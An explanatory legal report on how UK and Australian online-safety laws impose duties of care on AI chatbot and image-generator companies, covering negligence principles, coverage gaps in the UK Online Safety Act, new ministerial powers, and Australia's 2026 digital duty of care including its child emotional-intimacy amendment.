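# Duties of care for AI companies in online-safety law: who must find and prevent harmful content

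## What is a duty of care, and why are legislators applying it to AI companies?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, and employers owe one to their staff. Historically, judges mostly applied it case by case, to decide whether an injured person could recover money from whoever caused the injury. In 2023 the UK Parliament applied the idea to social media and other online services in the Online Safety Act. Legislators in several countries are now extending such laws, or writing new ones, to cover companies whose products generate content themselves, such as chatbots and image generators. Many of these companies are both developers, which train AI models, and operators, which offer a service to the public using their own model or someone else's.

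### The duty in negligence

In England and the many countries whose law descends from England's, the duty of care is part of negligence, the area of law under which people claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. Its modern form dates from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 House of Lords decision. May Donoghue said she had fallen ill after drinking from a bottle of ginger beer that contained a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the bottle, so Donoghue had no contract to sue on. The judges held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the eventual consumer when nobody can check the goods for defects along the way.

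A claimant has to establish that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant's behaviour fell short of reasonable care, that this breach caused the damage, and that the damage was not too remote or unforeseeable. *Online harm reduction* (2019), by Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former government official, lists these four requirements. The report later shaped the Online Safety Act.

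Suppose a bottle of cooking oil breaks in a supermarket aisle and nobody cleans it up for an hour. A customer slips and breaks her wrist. The supermarket owes a duty of care to the people it invites in, and it breached that duty because leaving oil on the floor for an hour falls short of reasonable care. The oil caused her fall, since she would not have fallen without it, and a broken wrist is the sort of damage anyone would expect from an oily floor. Her claim fails if any of these elements is missing. For example, there would be no breach if the bottle had broken ten seconds before she arrived, because even a careful shop could not have reached it in time. There would be no causation if she had fallen because she fainted.

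Negligence law compensates individuals after they have been harmed. As Woods and Perrin point out, it does not exist to punish anyone or to set standards for an industry. It is also poorly suited to online harms. Courts have been reluctant to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness, which leaves a lot of suffering without a remedy. Claimants face even more difficult case law when they want to hold a defendant responsible for a third party's actions, as they do when they sue a platform over another user's abuse.

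### A statutory duty for online platforms

Parliament has often filled gaps in negligence law by writing duties of care into statute. Woods and Perrin took their main model from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which applies to almost every employer in Britain. The Act leaves employers to assess their own risks and decide what to do about them, rather than setting detailed rules for each workplace. A regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, supervises them. It can approve codes of practice, order improvements, prohibit a dangerous activity and, as a last resort, prosecute. It can act before anyone is hurt. For example, a safety inspector who visits the supermarket will ask who looks for spills and how often, and can order the manager to set up a routine even if no customer has slipped.

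In early 2018 Woods and Perrin began publishing a proposal to do the same for social media, in a series of blog posts for the charity Carnegie UK Trust. They argued that a social network is like an office, a bar or a theme park, in that a company owns the place, decides how it works, and should be responsible for the foreseeable risks of those decisions. *Internet Harm Reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) described a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The law would set the outcome and let each company choose how to achieve it. Companies would have to do more where the risk was greater, so a service popular with children would need more safeguards than one for adults.

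The regulator would work in a cycle borrowed from pollution control. It would agree with the company on a way to measure a harm, such as how often children on the service encounter bullying. They would take the measurement, the company would spend money on bringing the number down, and they would measure again. If the number did not fall, or the company refused to cooperate, the regulator could impose sanctions. Woods and Perrin wanted Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to do this work, funded by the companies it supervised.

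One standing objection was that the evidence showed only a correlation between social media and harm. Woods and Perrin answered with a version of the precautionary principle that a British government group on risk assessment drew up after the public-health controversies of the 1990s. It allows a regulator to act when there is good reason to expect harm but too little science to measure the risk, while the activity continues under supervision. They thought companies should welcome this because the likely alternative was a politician banning something in a panic.

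According to Carnegie UK Trust, the government adopted the approach in a 2019 White Paper. The Online Safety Act Network, a civil-society group that Woods advises, describes the 2018 proposal as the framework for the 2023 Act.

### Notice-and-takedown and systems duties

The proposal broke with how most countries had treated internet companies until then. According to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023), legislators around the world decided from the 1990s onwards to hold online services liable only after an actual breach of law, for instance when a service knew of illegal material, and never for failing to anticipate harm. Legislators feared that treating a website as the publisher of everything its users wrote would hold back new products.

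The practical result is notice-and-takedown. When somebody reports a post, the company reviews it and removes it if it is unlawful. A company that acts promptly is protected from liability. This system costs little to run, and it spares the company from reading everything its users write. But it also gives the company little reason to search for unlawful content, since it has to act only on content it knows about.

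Under a systems duty, the regulator instead judges the company's processes and design as a whole, so a company with good safeguards is not in breach just because one harmful item slips through. But a company can remove every post that anyone reports and still be in breach if its recommendation software keeps steering teenagers towards similar posts that nobody has reported. Woods and Perrin saw an advantage for free speech in this approach, since the regulator would examine the design of a service and would not rule on individual posts. That advantage is real but limited, because a company that must reduce the amount of some harmful content will end up removing or hiding individual posts, whoever makes the decision.

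### Why generative AI strains both models

Notice-and-takedown depends on a user having written something that stays in one place, where other people can see it and complain. A chatbot conversation meets none of these conditions. The company's own system writes the reply in a private exchange, and the next person who asks much the same question will get different wording, which may be harmless or may be worse. If someone reports a dangerous answer, the company has little to take down. Often no one will report it, because the only person who saw it is a child, or an adult who wanted that answer. Chatbot companies also have a much weaker claim to the protection legislators gave to companies that stored other people's words, because their own models produce the words.

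Systems duties are a better fit for AI, and in one respect they suit it more than they suited social media. Woods and Perrin argued that everything on a social network is "a result of corporate decisions". That was an overstatement, because millions of users were writing the posts. It is closer to the truth for a chatbot, because the company chooses the training, the standing instructions, the filters and whether the system remembers earlier conversations.

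The most basic remaining difficulty is scope. The 2019 proposal covered services that had a strong element of communication between users and displayed users' content publicly or to a large group. But a chatbot that talks to one person at a time displays nothing to anyone else. The problem remains in current law. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* confirms that some chatbots fall outside the Online Safety Act altogether.

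Measurement is also harder. A regulator can survey what people encounter on a social network, and researchers can look at public posts, but neither can see private conversations. Woods and Perrin had also expressly ruled out constant general monitoring of what people do on a service. Human reviewers inside the company are of limited help. Kretschmer and colleagues note that AI systems produce too much output for people to evaluate each result, that rare failures may not appear even in a representative sample, and that a reviewer who finds one may be too late to prevent its effects.

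Harm can also build up over many messages, even if no single one is harmful. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives the example of a child who repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. Each reply may be unobjectionable, yet the child may come to rely on the chatbot and stop talking to the friends. Researchers have yet to establish how often this happens or what follows from it. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* looks at chatbots that companies design to act as a friend, partner or character over many conversations. It argues that some vulnerabilities emerge only through the interaction itself, so nobody can fully specify them beforehand. If that is right, a duty that depends on foreseeable harm is harder to apply, because a company could reply that it had no way of knowing which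 users would become vulnerable. But the company can probably foresee the pattern of harm without knowing whom it will affect, much as a supermarket can foresee that someone will slip without knowing who.

Kretschmer and colleagues, writing about the draft of the EU's AI Act, objected to starting with the vast range of harmful things an AI system might produce and working out measures to prevent each one. They preferred to rely on liability after a breach, which would push a firm to know what went into its system and how to retrain it. Their approach requires less foresight from companies and regulators, but someone has to be harmed before a firm is held liable.

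### Three routes to liability

A company that fails in its duty can face a regulatory penalty, a claim for civil damages or a criminal prosecution. These differ in who brings the case and what that party has to prove.

In the regulatory route, a public body investigates the company and can fine it or order it to change its service. Woods and Perrin proposed large fines set as a proportion of turnover, and possible personal fines for directors. The regulator need not find a victim or prove that the company caused an injury. In January 2026, for example, Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which runs a companion chatbot with between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK. According to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026), Ofcom is examining whether Novi complied with the rule that sites allowing pornographic material must use highly effective age checks.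 Ofcom can decide whether the checks were good enough without identifying a child who got past them.

Civil damages go to the person harmed or their family. The claimant can sue in negligence, or under a statute that gives harmed individuals a private right of action, which lets them go to court without waiting for a regulator. The hard part is usually proving causation. Someone harmed after months of conversations with a chatbot will often have had other troubles, and the company's lawyers will point to them. Woods and Perrin left individual claims out of their scheme because they wanted the regulator to concentrate on systemic failures; designated organisations could bring a "super-complaint" instead. The drawback is that a fine does not compensate the person who was hurt.

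In the criminal route, the state prosecutes, must meet a higher standard of proof, and can sometimes seek prison sentences for individuals. The law may criminalise the content itself, as with child sexual abuse material, or the breach of the duty. Under British waste law, for example, a business that breaches its duty of care over the waste it handles commits a crime. Woods and Perrin advised caution about strong criminal sanctions where speech is at stake. A manager who fears prosecution has a strong incentive to block lawful material along with the unlawful.

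The routes can overlap. After the fall in the supermarket, the customer could sue over her injured wrist, an inspector could order the company to adopt a cleaning routine, and a prosecutor could charge the company if the case were serious enough.

### Why legislators are acting now

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, draws on a survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, along with their parents, in August and September. Children of the Digital Age reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months, though Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the 81% for ages 11 to 17. Among 2,081 adults in Great Britain, the figure was 64%.

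Of the children who use chatbots, 35% do so every day and 82% every week, according to the Bangladeshi news outlet bdnews24 (2026), reporting in Bengali on the same survey. Schoolwork is a common reason, at 53%. Only 9% said they used a chatbot for company or someone to talk to, or about 7% of all the online children surveyed. Role-play is more common. Slightly over a third of those aged 13 to 17 had tried it with a chatbot.

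These figures record what children say they do and, as Children of the Digital Age points out, do not show that chatbots harmed anyone. A legislator who relies on them is reasoning from wide exposure and plausible risk, much as Woods and Perrin did about social media.

Two events in early 2026 made the matter urgent. In January, users of the social network X were getting its built-in chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Ofcom began an investigation and published an update on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). In February, there was a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It later emerged that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier and had not told the police.

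## Which AI chatbots does the UK's Online Safety Act cover?

The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if the chatbot, or the service it is part of, fits one of three categories that Parliament designed mainly for websites and social networks. Most chatbots that children use fit at least one. In April 2026, Parliament gave ministers the power to extend the Act by regulation to chatbots outside these categories, but by early December they appeared not to have used it.

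### What the Act requires

Ofcom lists the three categories. User-to-user services let people share images, messages, comments or other data with each other. Search services let people search more than one website or database. The third category covers services that publish pornographic images, video or audio, including through a chatbot. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for MPs, gives social networks, forums and dating apps as examples of user-to-user services, and Google and Bing as examples of search services. Companies based abroad are covered if their service has links with the UK.

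Companies that run user-to-user and search services have the heaviest duties. They must assess the risk that people will use their services for crime, take measures to reduce that risk, and have a system for removing illegal content. For "priority offences", which include terrorism, child sexual abuse and drug dealing, they must act without waiting for complaints. These duties have applied since March 2025. If children are likely to use a service, the company must also protect them from some lawful but harmful content, such as posts that encourage eating disorders or bullying. Pornography services have a much narrower duty, in force since July 2025, to keep children out with "highly effective" age checks.

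People who helped to design the Act disagree with Ofcom about how much proactive work the Act demands. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, complained to a House of Lords inquiry in November that Ofcom had denied that platforms have any duty to scan for illegal content, although the Act refers to preventing access to it (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Lorna Woods told the same session that Ofcom's codes of practice, which list measures a company can follow to comply, concentrate on things the Act mentions by name, such as takedown systems and age checks. Both witnesses have a stake in the Act's reputation, but their criticism matters for AI because takedown achieves little against a chatbot, so a regulator that concentrates on it will require little of chatbot companies.

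Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026) gives a fuller formula for the new rules on children's social media accounts, with the limit set as £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Under that formula, a company with revenue of £1 billion could be fined £100 million, and one with revenue of £20 million could be fined £18 million, nearly a year's revenue. Ofcom can also ask a court to order other businesses to stop serving an offending company, or to block access to its site.

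### How a chatbot escapes

A chatbot is outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague to a chatbot built into a social network and asks for a picture of her naked. The network is a user-to-user service and the chatbot is part of it, so the company should already have considered that people would use the tool this way and done something about it. If he posts the picture, the Act treats it like any other picture a user posts. Intimate image abuse is a priority offence, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) notes in its March consultation paper, *Growing up in the online world* (2026). The network therefore has to take proactive steps against such pictures. The Act's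 illegal content duties are also why Ofcom could investigate X over the Grok images.

He then makes the same request in a standalone app that doesn't let users talk to each other or search the web. If the app produces the picture, it can generate pornography, so the operator must check its users' ages. The man is an adult, so he passes the check and gets his picture. The age-check duty doesn't require the operator to consider the colleague. He may well have committed a crime, since English law already prohibits creating such images, but enforcing that law against him is up to the police.

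If the app's filters block all nudity, he gets no picture. But the app then meets all three conditions, so its operator has no duties under the Act about anything else it produces. For example, the Act doesn't require the operator to plan for another user asking for a terrorist group's recruitment poster, though it does require the social network to.

| Type of chatbot | Where it falls in the Act | What the company must do |
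|---|---|---|
| Built into a social network | Part of a user-to-user service | Reduce illegal content, and protect children from harmful content if they are likely to use it |
| Standalone, searches the web | Search service | Much the same, for search content |
| Standalone, no search, can generate pornography | Pornography service | Check ages |
| Standalone, no search, cannot generate pornography | Outside the Act | Nothing |

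Small changes to a product can therefore move it from one row to another. Adding a gallery where users share pictures with each other makes it a user-to-user service, and a chatbot that stops searching the web may no longer be covered by the Act. These features have little to do with how dangerous the chatbot is. Home Office and justice ministers conceded in a *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the Act has "an uneven application" to generative AI.

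The government's consultation response, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world: government response* (2026), says the Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most, presumably because the big general-purpose chatbots now search the web. However, the Act's duties on search services concern search content, and a chatbot that can search the web will often answer from its model alone. A company could argue that such an answer is not a search result, and the government's documents do not settle the point.

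### Section 216A

The government responded to the gap with section 216A, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserted into the Online Safety Act. It took effect on 29 April, the day the new Act became law. The section allows the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, to amend the Online Safety Act by regulation, but imposes no duties itself. Any amendment must be intended to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

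The definitions are broad. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of the service can do so and AI content is a small share of the total. This includes chatbots, image generators and shopping sites with an AI assistant. "Illegal AI-generated content" is content that is both illegal and AI-generated.

Ministers can give operators of AI services duties to assess and reduce illegal content that are the same as, or similar to, those of social networks and search engines. They can require operators to report AI-generated child abuse content, as social networks must, and to pay fees towards Ofcom's costs. They can also give Ofcom its usual powers over these companies, including the power to demand information, issue codes of practice and impose fines. Some duties on social networks apply only to content linked to priority offences, but ministers can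 extend the equivalent duties on AI services to all illegal content.

They can also exempt some kinds of service, which the shopping site's owner would probably want. If the regulations cover foreign services, they must include a test of links to the UK like the existing one. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which explains the clause to Parliament, describes that test. People in the UK must be able to use the service, and there must be reasonable grounds to believe that illegal AI content on it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

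The main limit on regulations under section 216A is that they must relate to crime. If a standalone chatbot gave a 14-year-old tips for hiding an eating disorder from her parents, the regulations would not cover the advice unless it amounted to an offence. If the chatbot were part of a social network, the Act's children's duties would require the company to prevent such advice, because content that promotes eating disorders is on the Act's list of material harmful to children.

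Woods described this limit as an accident of procedure in an interview for *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026), conducted while the bill was before Parliament. The government put its clause into a bill about crime, so the clause had to be about crime. She called the result "a partial solution" because people's worries about chatbots extend to mental health and addiction.

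### Should ministers be able to rewrite the Act?

Section 216A is a Henry VIII clause, the British term for a provision that lets ministers change an Act of Parliament without a new Act. Parliament must approve any regulations made under it, and can debate but not amend them. Woods told Yan that the power amounted to "a third of the Online Safety Act". Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer at Brunel University, called the remaining parliamentary supervision extremely limited, but said the approach was not dramatically new, because ministers could already add offences to the Act's list by regulation.

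Other critics worried more about whether rules made this way would last. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK thought that shortcuts leave loopholes for companies to exploit. Companies may also find the rules easier to challenge in court, since British judges can strike down a minister's regulations but not an Act of Parliament. Owen Bennett, a former head of international online safety at Ofcom, thinks the controversial Online Safety Act survives because governments can say that it came out of years of public argument. They lose that defence if the minister of the day can rewrite it.

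In its memorandum, the government gives two main reasons for the power. The first is that the technology changes quickly and a new bill might be years away. The second is that the government did not yet know which measures would work on chatbots, so it could not write detailed duties into the bill before consulting. It described the power as "appropriately constrained and predictable" because ministers can use it only for the two stated purposes and the new duties would resemble existing ones. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, partly agreed, telling Yan that the amendments did not necessarily give ministers unlimited power because they were tied to specific harms.

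The purpose of the power is limited, but I don't think the text makes its content predictable. The word "includes" introduces the list of things regulations may do, so the list is not exhaustive, and ministers may amend any provision of the Act except section 234, which defines harm.

The argument that too little was known is stronger, since nobody had tested such duties on chatbots. But it also supports waiting and then passing a proper bill, unless speed matters.

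### New crimes for image generators

The Crime and Policing Act also creates offences that target AI tools, whether or not the Online Safety Act covers the service. According to *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, it becomes a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images or a generator of fake intimate images. It was already illegal to make or possess AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but someone could lawfully own a model that they had tuned to produce it. The offence on intimate images is aimed at "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a nude one.

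Companies can commit both offences. Under another section of the same Act, in force since 29 June, an organisation is guilty of a crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. A firm that sells a nudification app therefore cannot easily avoid liability by blaming one executive.

The offences cover the case of the man with his colleague's photograph only if he used a tool that someone made or adapted to generate intimate images. If he used a general-purpose image generator with weak filters, a prosecutor would have to argue that it counts as a generator of intimate images even though its developer made it to draw anything. A systems duty would be a better way to regulate that developer, because Ofcom could assess whether the filters were good enough without proving a crime.

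The Act also requires user-to-user and search services to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of someone reporting it, but that rule does not apply to a standalone generator.

### Section 214A and the plan for chatbot breaks

A second Act, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, became law on the same day and added section 214A to the Online Safety Act. Under this section, ministers can require any internet service they specify to keep out children under a chosen age or restrict what those children can do there, for example by limiting hours of use or switching off particular features. The harm need not involve a crime, and the service need not fit any of the Online Safety Act's three categories, so ministers can use section 214A on standalone chatbots and on lawful but harmful content. The section does not protect adults, so neither power applies if an adult becomes dependent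 on a companion chatbot that says nothing illegal.

Section 214A also requires ministers to make whatever regulations they consider appropriate in response to DSIT's consultation from March to May, which drew more than 116,000 responses. The government announced its decisions in two stages.

The first stage, in June, covered sexual uses of chatbots. In DSIT's *Growing up in the online world: progress statement* (2026), the government promised to bar under-18s from chatbots whose main purpose is sexual relationships. General-purpose chatbots would stay open to children, but users would have to prove they were adults before using any feature that enables sexually explicit conversation.

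The second stage followed on 15 July, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026). Chatbots will have to impose regular breaks on users under 18. The government has not decided how long or how frequent the breaks should be, and will take advice from a panel of experts. Chatbots that businesses typically use for customer service will be exempt. The government also promised stronger action on chatbots that give children harmful mental health advice, and did not rule out banning children from some of them.

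The argument for breaks relies largely on responses to the government's consultation. Of those who answered the full version, 80% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, and 59% of the respondents aged 16 to 21 wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. These respondents are not a representative sample, and their worries are not evidence that breaks work. The government's trials with about 300 families tested limits on social media, not chatbot breaks. Children can also get around a ten-minute break by opening another chatbot.

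To give breaks only to under-18s, an operator has to know which of its users are under 18, but the government said in June that it would not put general-purpose chatbots behind an age check. Operators could rely on the age a user declares, which is easy to lie about, or estimate it from the conversation, which will sometimes give the wrong answer. The July response leaves the question of how to identify under-18s to the regulations.

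### What ministers had done by December 2026

The government's first regulations on children's access, laid before Parliament on 8 December, cover social media. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's announcement *Childhood first* (2026), platforms will have to use highly effective age checks to keep out under-16s from 26 May 2027. The rules apply to services that let users see other users' content and that have either an infinite feed or persuasive features such as displayed likes. Reuters' *Britain's sweeping social media ban for under-16s to begin in May 2027* (2026) reports that Ofcom will publish the list of services earlier in May 2027.

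These rules do not cover a standalone chatbot, because it does not show users other people's posts. A 15-year-old will probably lose her social media account and the chatbot inside it, but she can still use a chatbot in a separate app.

DCMS has promised more regulations by May 2027 on contact with strangers, livestreaming, overnight curfews and the use of social media without an account. The chatbot measures are not on that list. The government does not appear to have dropped them, since DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, still has an entry on how mandatory breaks will work. In July the government gave itself a year to introduce the remaining regulations.

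Ministers do not appear to have laid draft regulations under section 216A, more than seven months after obtaining the power on the grounds that they needed to move quickly. The Crime and Policing Act requires them to report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they lay a draft first. Until regulations are in force, an operator whose chatbot meets Ofcom's three conditions has no duty under the Online Safety Act to look for or prevent illegal content.

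## What does Australia's digital duty of care require of AI services?

Australia's Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026 on 25 November. The law requires companies that run online services, including AI chatbots, to protect all their users from seriously harmful material and conduct, and to protect under-18s from a longer list of harms. That list includes chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and make a child dependent on them. Companies that breach the duty will face fines and user lawsuits. The duty starts about a year from now.

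Australia's digital duty of care came from an official review of the Online Safety Act 2021, led by Delia Rickard. She recommended a duty on services to take "reasonable steps to address and prevent foreseeable harms", which is close to what Woods and Perrin had proposed in Britain. The government announced in November 2024 that it would legislate, but it did not respond to the review in full until 14 April 2026, according to the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026). The government published a draft bill on 8 September and gave the public two weeks to comment. The House of Representatives passed an amended bill on 28 October, and the Senate amended it again four weeks later. The September draft is still a good guide to how the law works, but because of these amendments some of its wording will differ from the Act's.

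### Which services does it cover?

The law sets minimum safety standards for online services including games, apps and AI chatbots, according to *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* also lists chatbot providers alongside social media companies. Neither article describes coverage as depending on whether users can see each other's posts or whether the chatbot searches the web, the features that matter in the UK.

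Australia will require the operator of a standalone chatbot to protect a 14-year-old user from the chatbot's tips for hiding an eating disorder, because eating disorders are among the subjects that call for extra protection for under-18s. The same operator may have no duties under the UK's Online Safety Act.

An image generator that people use through an app or website would presumably be covered too. In *Australia's digital duty of care reforms*, the law firm Lander & Rogers described the draft as applying to a broad range of online service providers and treated AI services as one of the draft's main targets.

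Low-risk services are outside the law. Anika Wells, the communications minister, gave a café's or a bookkeeper's website as examples, and said the government would work with small businesses to adjust the setting, according to So (2026), in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*. A small companion chatbot is a harder case, since it may have fewer users than a popular café's website and still be much more dangerous. The Rickard review proposed that obligations depend on both a service's number of users and its risk, including its features and how likely children are to use it, as the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* explains. If eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, follows that approach, a companion chatbot will not be exempt just because it is small.

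### The core duty

The central provision is section 26, which in the September draft required a company to "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment". How much a company must do depends partly on how serious the risk is and on the costs and benefits of the available ways to reduce it.

The bill limits the duty by defining "a safe online environment". Michael Davis, a research fellow in law at the University of Technology Sydney, writes in a commentary on the draft for the university (2026) that an environment counts as safe for adults if the service protects them from a set list of seriously harmful material and conduct. For children there is a second list, and companies must also protect them from certain design features. This structure seems to have survived the House's amendments, since *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026), an explainer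 from The Point published the week before the final vote, describes the duty in similar terms.

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot and discovers that, in a few very long conversations, it has encouraged suicidal users to kill themselves. Encouraging suicide is on the list for adults as well as children, so the company must act. It would compare options such as retraining the model, running a second program that checks each reply before the user sees it, and cutting off conversations at a certain length. Automatic checks cost little relative to the harm of a death, so the company would struggle to justify not using them. It could also pay staff to read every conversation. That might catch more, but it would be very expensive and users would lose their privacy. A company that chose good automatic checks over human readers would probably meet the duty, even if one harmful reply later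 got through.

Section 26A covers the factors companies must weigh. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), which reports on an inquiry held in November, examines cost and privacy separately under this section. It also examines whether section 26 sets a clear enough standard. These issues matter more for chatbots than for most social media, because finding harm in a private conversation requires a person or program to read it.

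### Harms to adults and harms to children

The list of harms for adults includes child sexual exploitation, sexual violence, physical violence, harassment and encouraging suicide. Children get these protections and more. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies must strengthen protections for under-18s against pornography, suicide and eating disorder content, and that users will have to prove their age to see pornography. Section 25E of the bill defines what is harmful to children.

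| | Adults | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful material, such as encouragement of suicide | Protected | Protected |
| Pornography and eating disorder content | Not protected | Protected |
| Design features such as endless feeds | Not protected, though companies must offer some controls | Protected |
| A chatbot that simulates intimacy and fosters dependence | Not protected | Protected |

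The law therefore does little for an adult who becomes dependent on a companion chatbot, unless the chatbot also produces something on the serious list. UK law has much the same gap.

The bill also excludes some material from its definitions. Under this heading, the Senate committee's report discusses public health and harm-reduction, public interest, and religious material. An exclusion for the first category could be hard to apply to chatbots. A clinic's leaflet on how to inject drugs more safely is harm-reduction material. A chatbot can give the same advice, but it might get the dose wrong, or keep answering when the user asks how much would be fatal. An operator that relied on an exclusion would have to tell these conversations apart.

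### Design features

The draft treats some features of online services as harmful to children in themselves. Davis lists recommender systems, endless feeds, counts of likes and other engagement, and disappearing content. He reads the draft as requiring platforms to remove such features for under-16s, and he expects many companies to find it easiest to remove them for 16- and 17-year-olds too.

These are features of social media, and most chatbots have no feed or likes. Chatbots can keep a child talking in other ways, such as remembering what she said last week, agreeing with everything she says, or ending each reply with a question. None of these is on Davis's list, though the list may not be complete. Australia has also barred under-16s from having social media accounts since December 2025, so the children these rules protect most strongly are already supposed to be off the services where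 the listed features are most obvious.

Adults have no equivalent protection. The draft instead requires companies to "manage design features appropriately", which includes giving users tools to control their experience. The government can specify these tools by regulation, and the first will be a switch that turns off algorithmic feeds. A future minister might use the same power to require a switch that turns off a chatbot's memory. Davis thinks this is a cumbersome way to deal with design risks, because the government would have to make a new rule for each tool. He would have relied on the general obligation to manage risks, along with good guidance.

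### The emotional-intimacy amendment

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, moved an amendment that added certain chatbot behaviour to the list of things harmful to children. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, quotes the amendment as covering chatbot output or behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it" as a substitute for human relationships. On the evening of 27 October, Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, had said in an address that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be "a huge wake up call" for Parliament. The government accepted Chaney's amendment, and the House passed the bill the next day.

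Each part of that sentence narrows the rule. The chatbot has to simulate intimacy and foster dependence, and that dependence has to replace relationships with people. A chatbot that plays a lovesick prince for one evening simulates intimacy but does not make a child dependent. A child may become so dependent on a homework assistant that she cannot write a paragraph alone, but the assistant does not simulate intimacy. The clearest case would be a companion that tells a lonely 13-year-old that it loves him, that his classmates do not understand him the way it does, and that it will be sad if he goes out. Most real conversations will fall between these examples, and whether a law can define emotional dependence well enough to sort them is a separate problem.

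The amendment's wording requires more than emotional intimacy. Because the amendment extends the definition of harmful material and conduct, the operator's obligation is presumably still to protect children so far as is reasonably practicable. An operator that had designed its chatbot carefully would then not automatically be in breach if a child became attached to it. Some reports therefore overstate the amendment by calling it a ban, including *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026), which says chatbots "will be barred from building emotional intimacy with children". Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* adds that the amendment does not prohibit children from using chatbots.

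Telecompaper describes the target as chatbots "designed to" simulate intimacy, but those words are not in the text that Bot Mutiny quotes. If a company had to intend the effect, a general-purpose chatbot would almost never be covered, because its developer built it to answer questions. Under the quoted wording, coverage depends on how the chatbot behaves, so a general-purpose chatbot that starts acting like a devoted friend after three months of nightly conversation could be covered too.

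The amendment is still the part of the law that fits chatbots best. It deals with harm that builds up over many messages, which a company would miss if it checked each reply separately. To comply, an operator would have to look at patterns, such as how many hours a child spends with the chatbot and what the chatbot says when the child tries to leave. The operator would also have to know which users are children. The bill has provisions on age checks, and the Senate committee's report examines whether they are proportionate and how they would affect privacy.

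Australia and the UK address the same concern with quite different rules. The UK plans to interrupt under-18s' conversations with regular breaks, whatever the topic. This is easy to verify, but it treats algebra help the same as romantic conversation. The Australian rule targets the behaviour people are worried about, but it will be much harder to enforce.

### Risk assessments and transparency

According to Smalley, companies must assess their risks in writing every year and identify major design changes that create new harms, such as endless scrolling. Stan adds that they must assess the risks of addictive design, including displays of popularity.

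For a chatbot, the most obvious design change is a new model. An operator may switch models several times a year, and each new one can behave differently in ways nobody planned. An annual assessment would therefore soon be out of date unless a new model counts as a major change, which it should. A chatbot that starts remembering past conversations, or speaking aloud in a warm voice, has changed more than a social network that adds endless scroll.

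The bill also has transparency requirements, a scheme to give researchers access to data, and provisions on test accounts that pose as ordinary users. Because chatbot conversations are private, these provisions may be more valuable for AI than for the services that legislators mainly had in mind. Conversations are also more sensitive than posts, so any data scheme would have to protect them.

### Nudify apps and takedown powers

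The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) gives the regulator, eSafety, a new power against nudify apps, meaning apps or websites designed mainly to generate fake nude material or mainly used for that. eSafety sends a notice to app stores and search engines, which must remove the app, links to it or advertising for it, normally within 24 hours. The notice does not go to the app's maker, who may be anonymous or abroad. This is sensible because an app that nobody can find or download loses most of its users, though people who already have it can keep using it.

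The word "mainly" excludes general-purpose tools. If the man with his colleague's photograph uses a dedicated nudify app, eSafety can have it removed from the app store. If he uses a popular image generator with weak filters, eSafety cannot use that power, because most people use the generator for other things. The regulator would have to rely on the duty of care and ask whether stronger filters were reasonably practicable, which they usually would be, since other companies have them.

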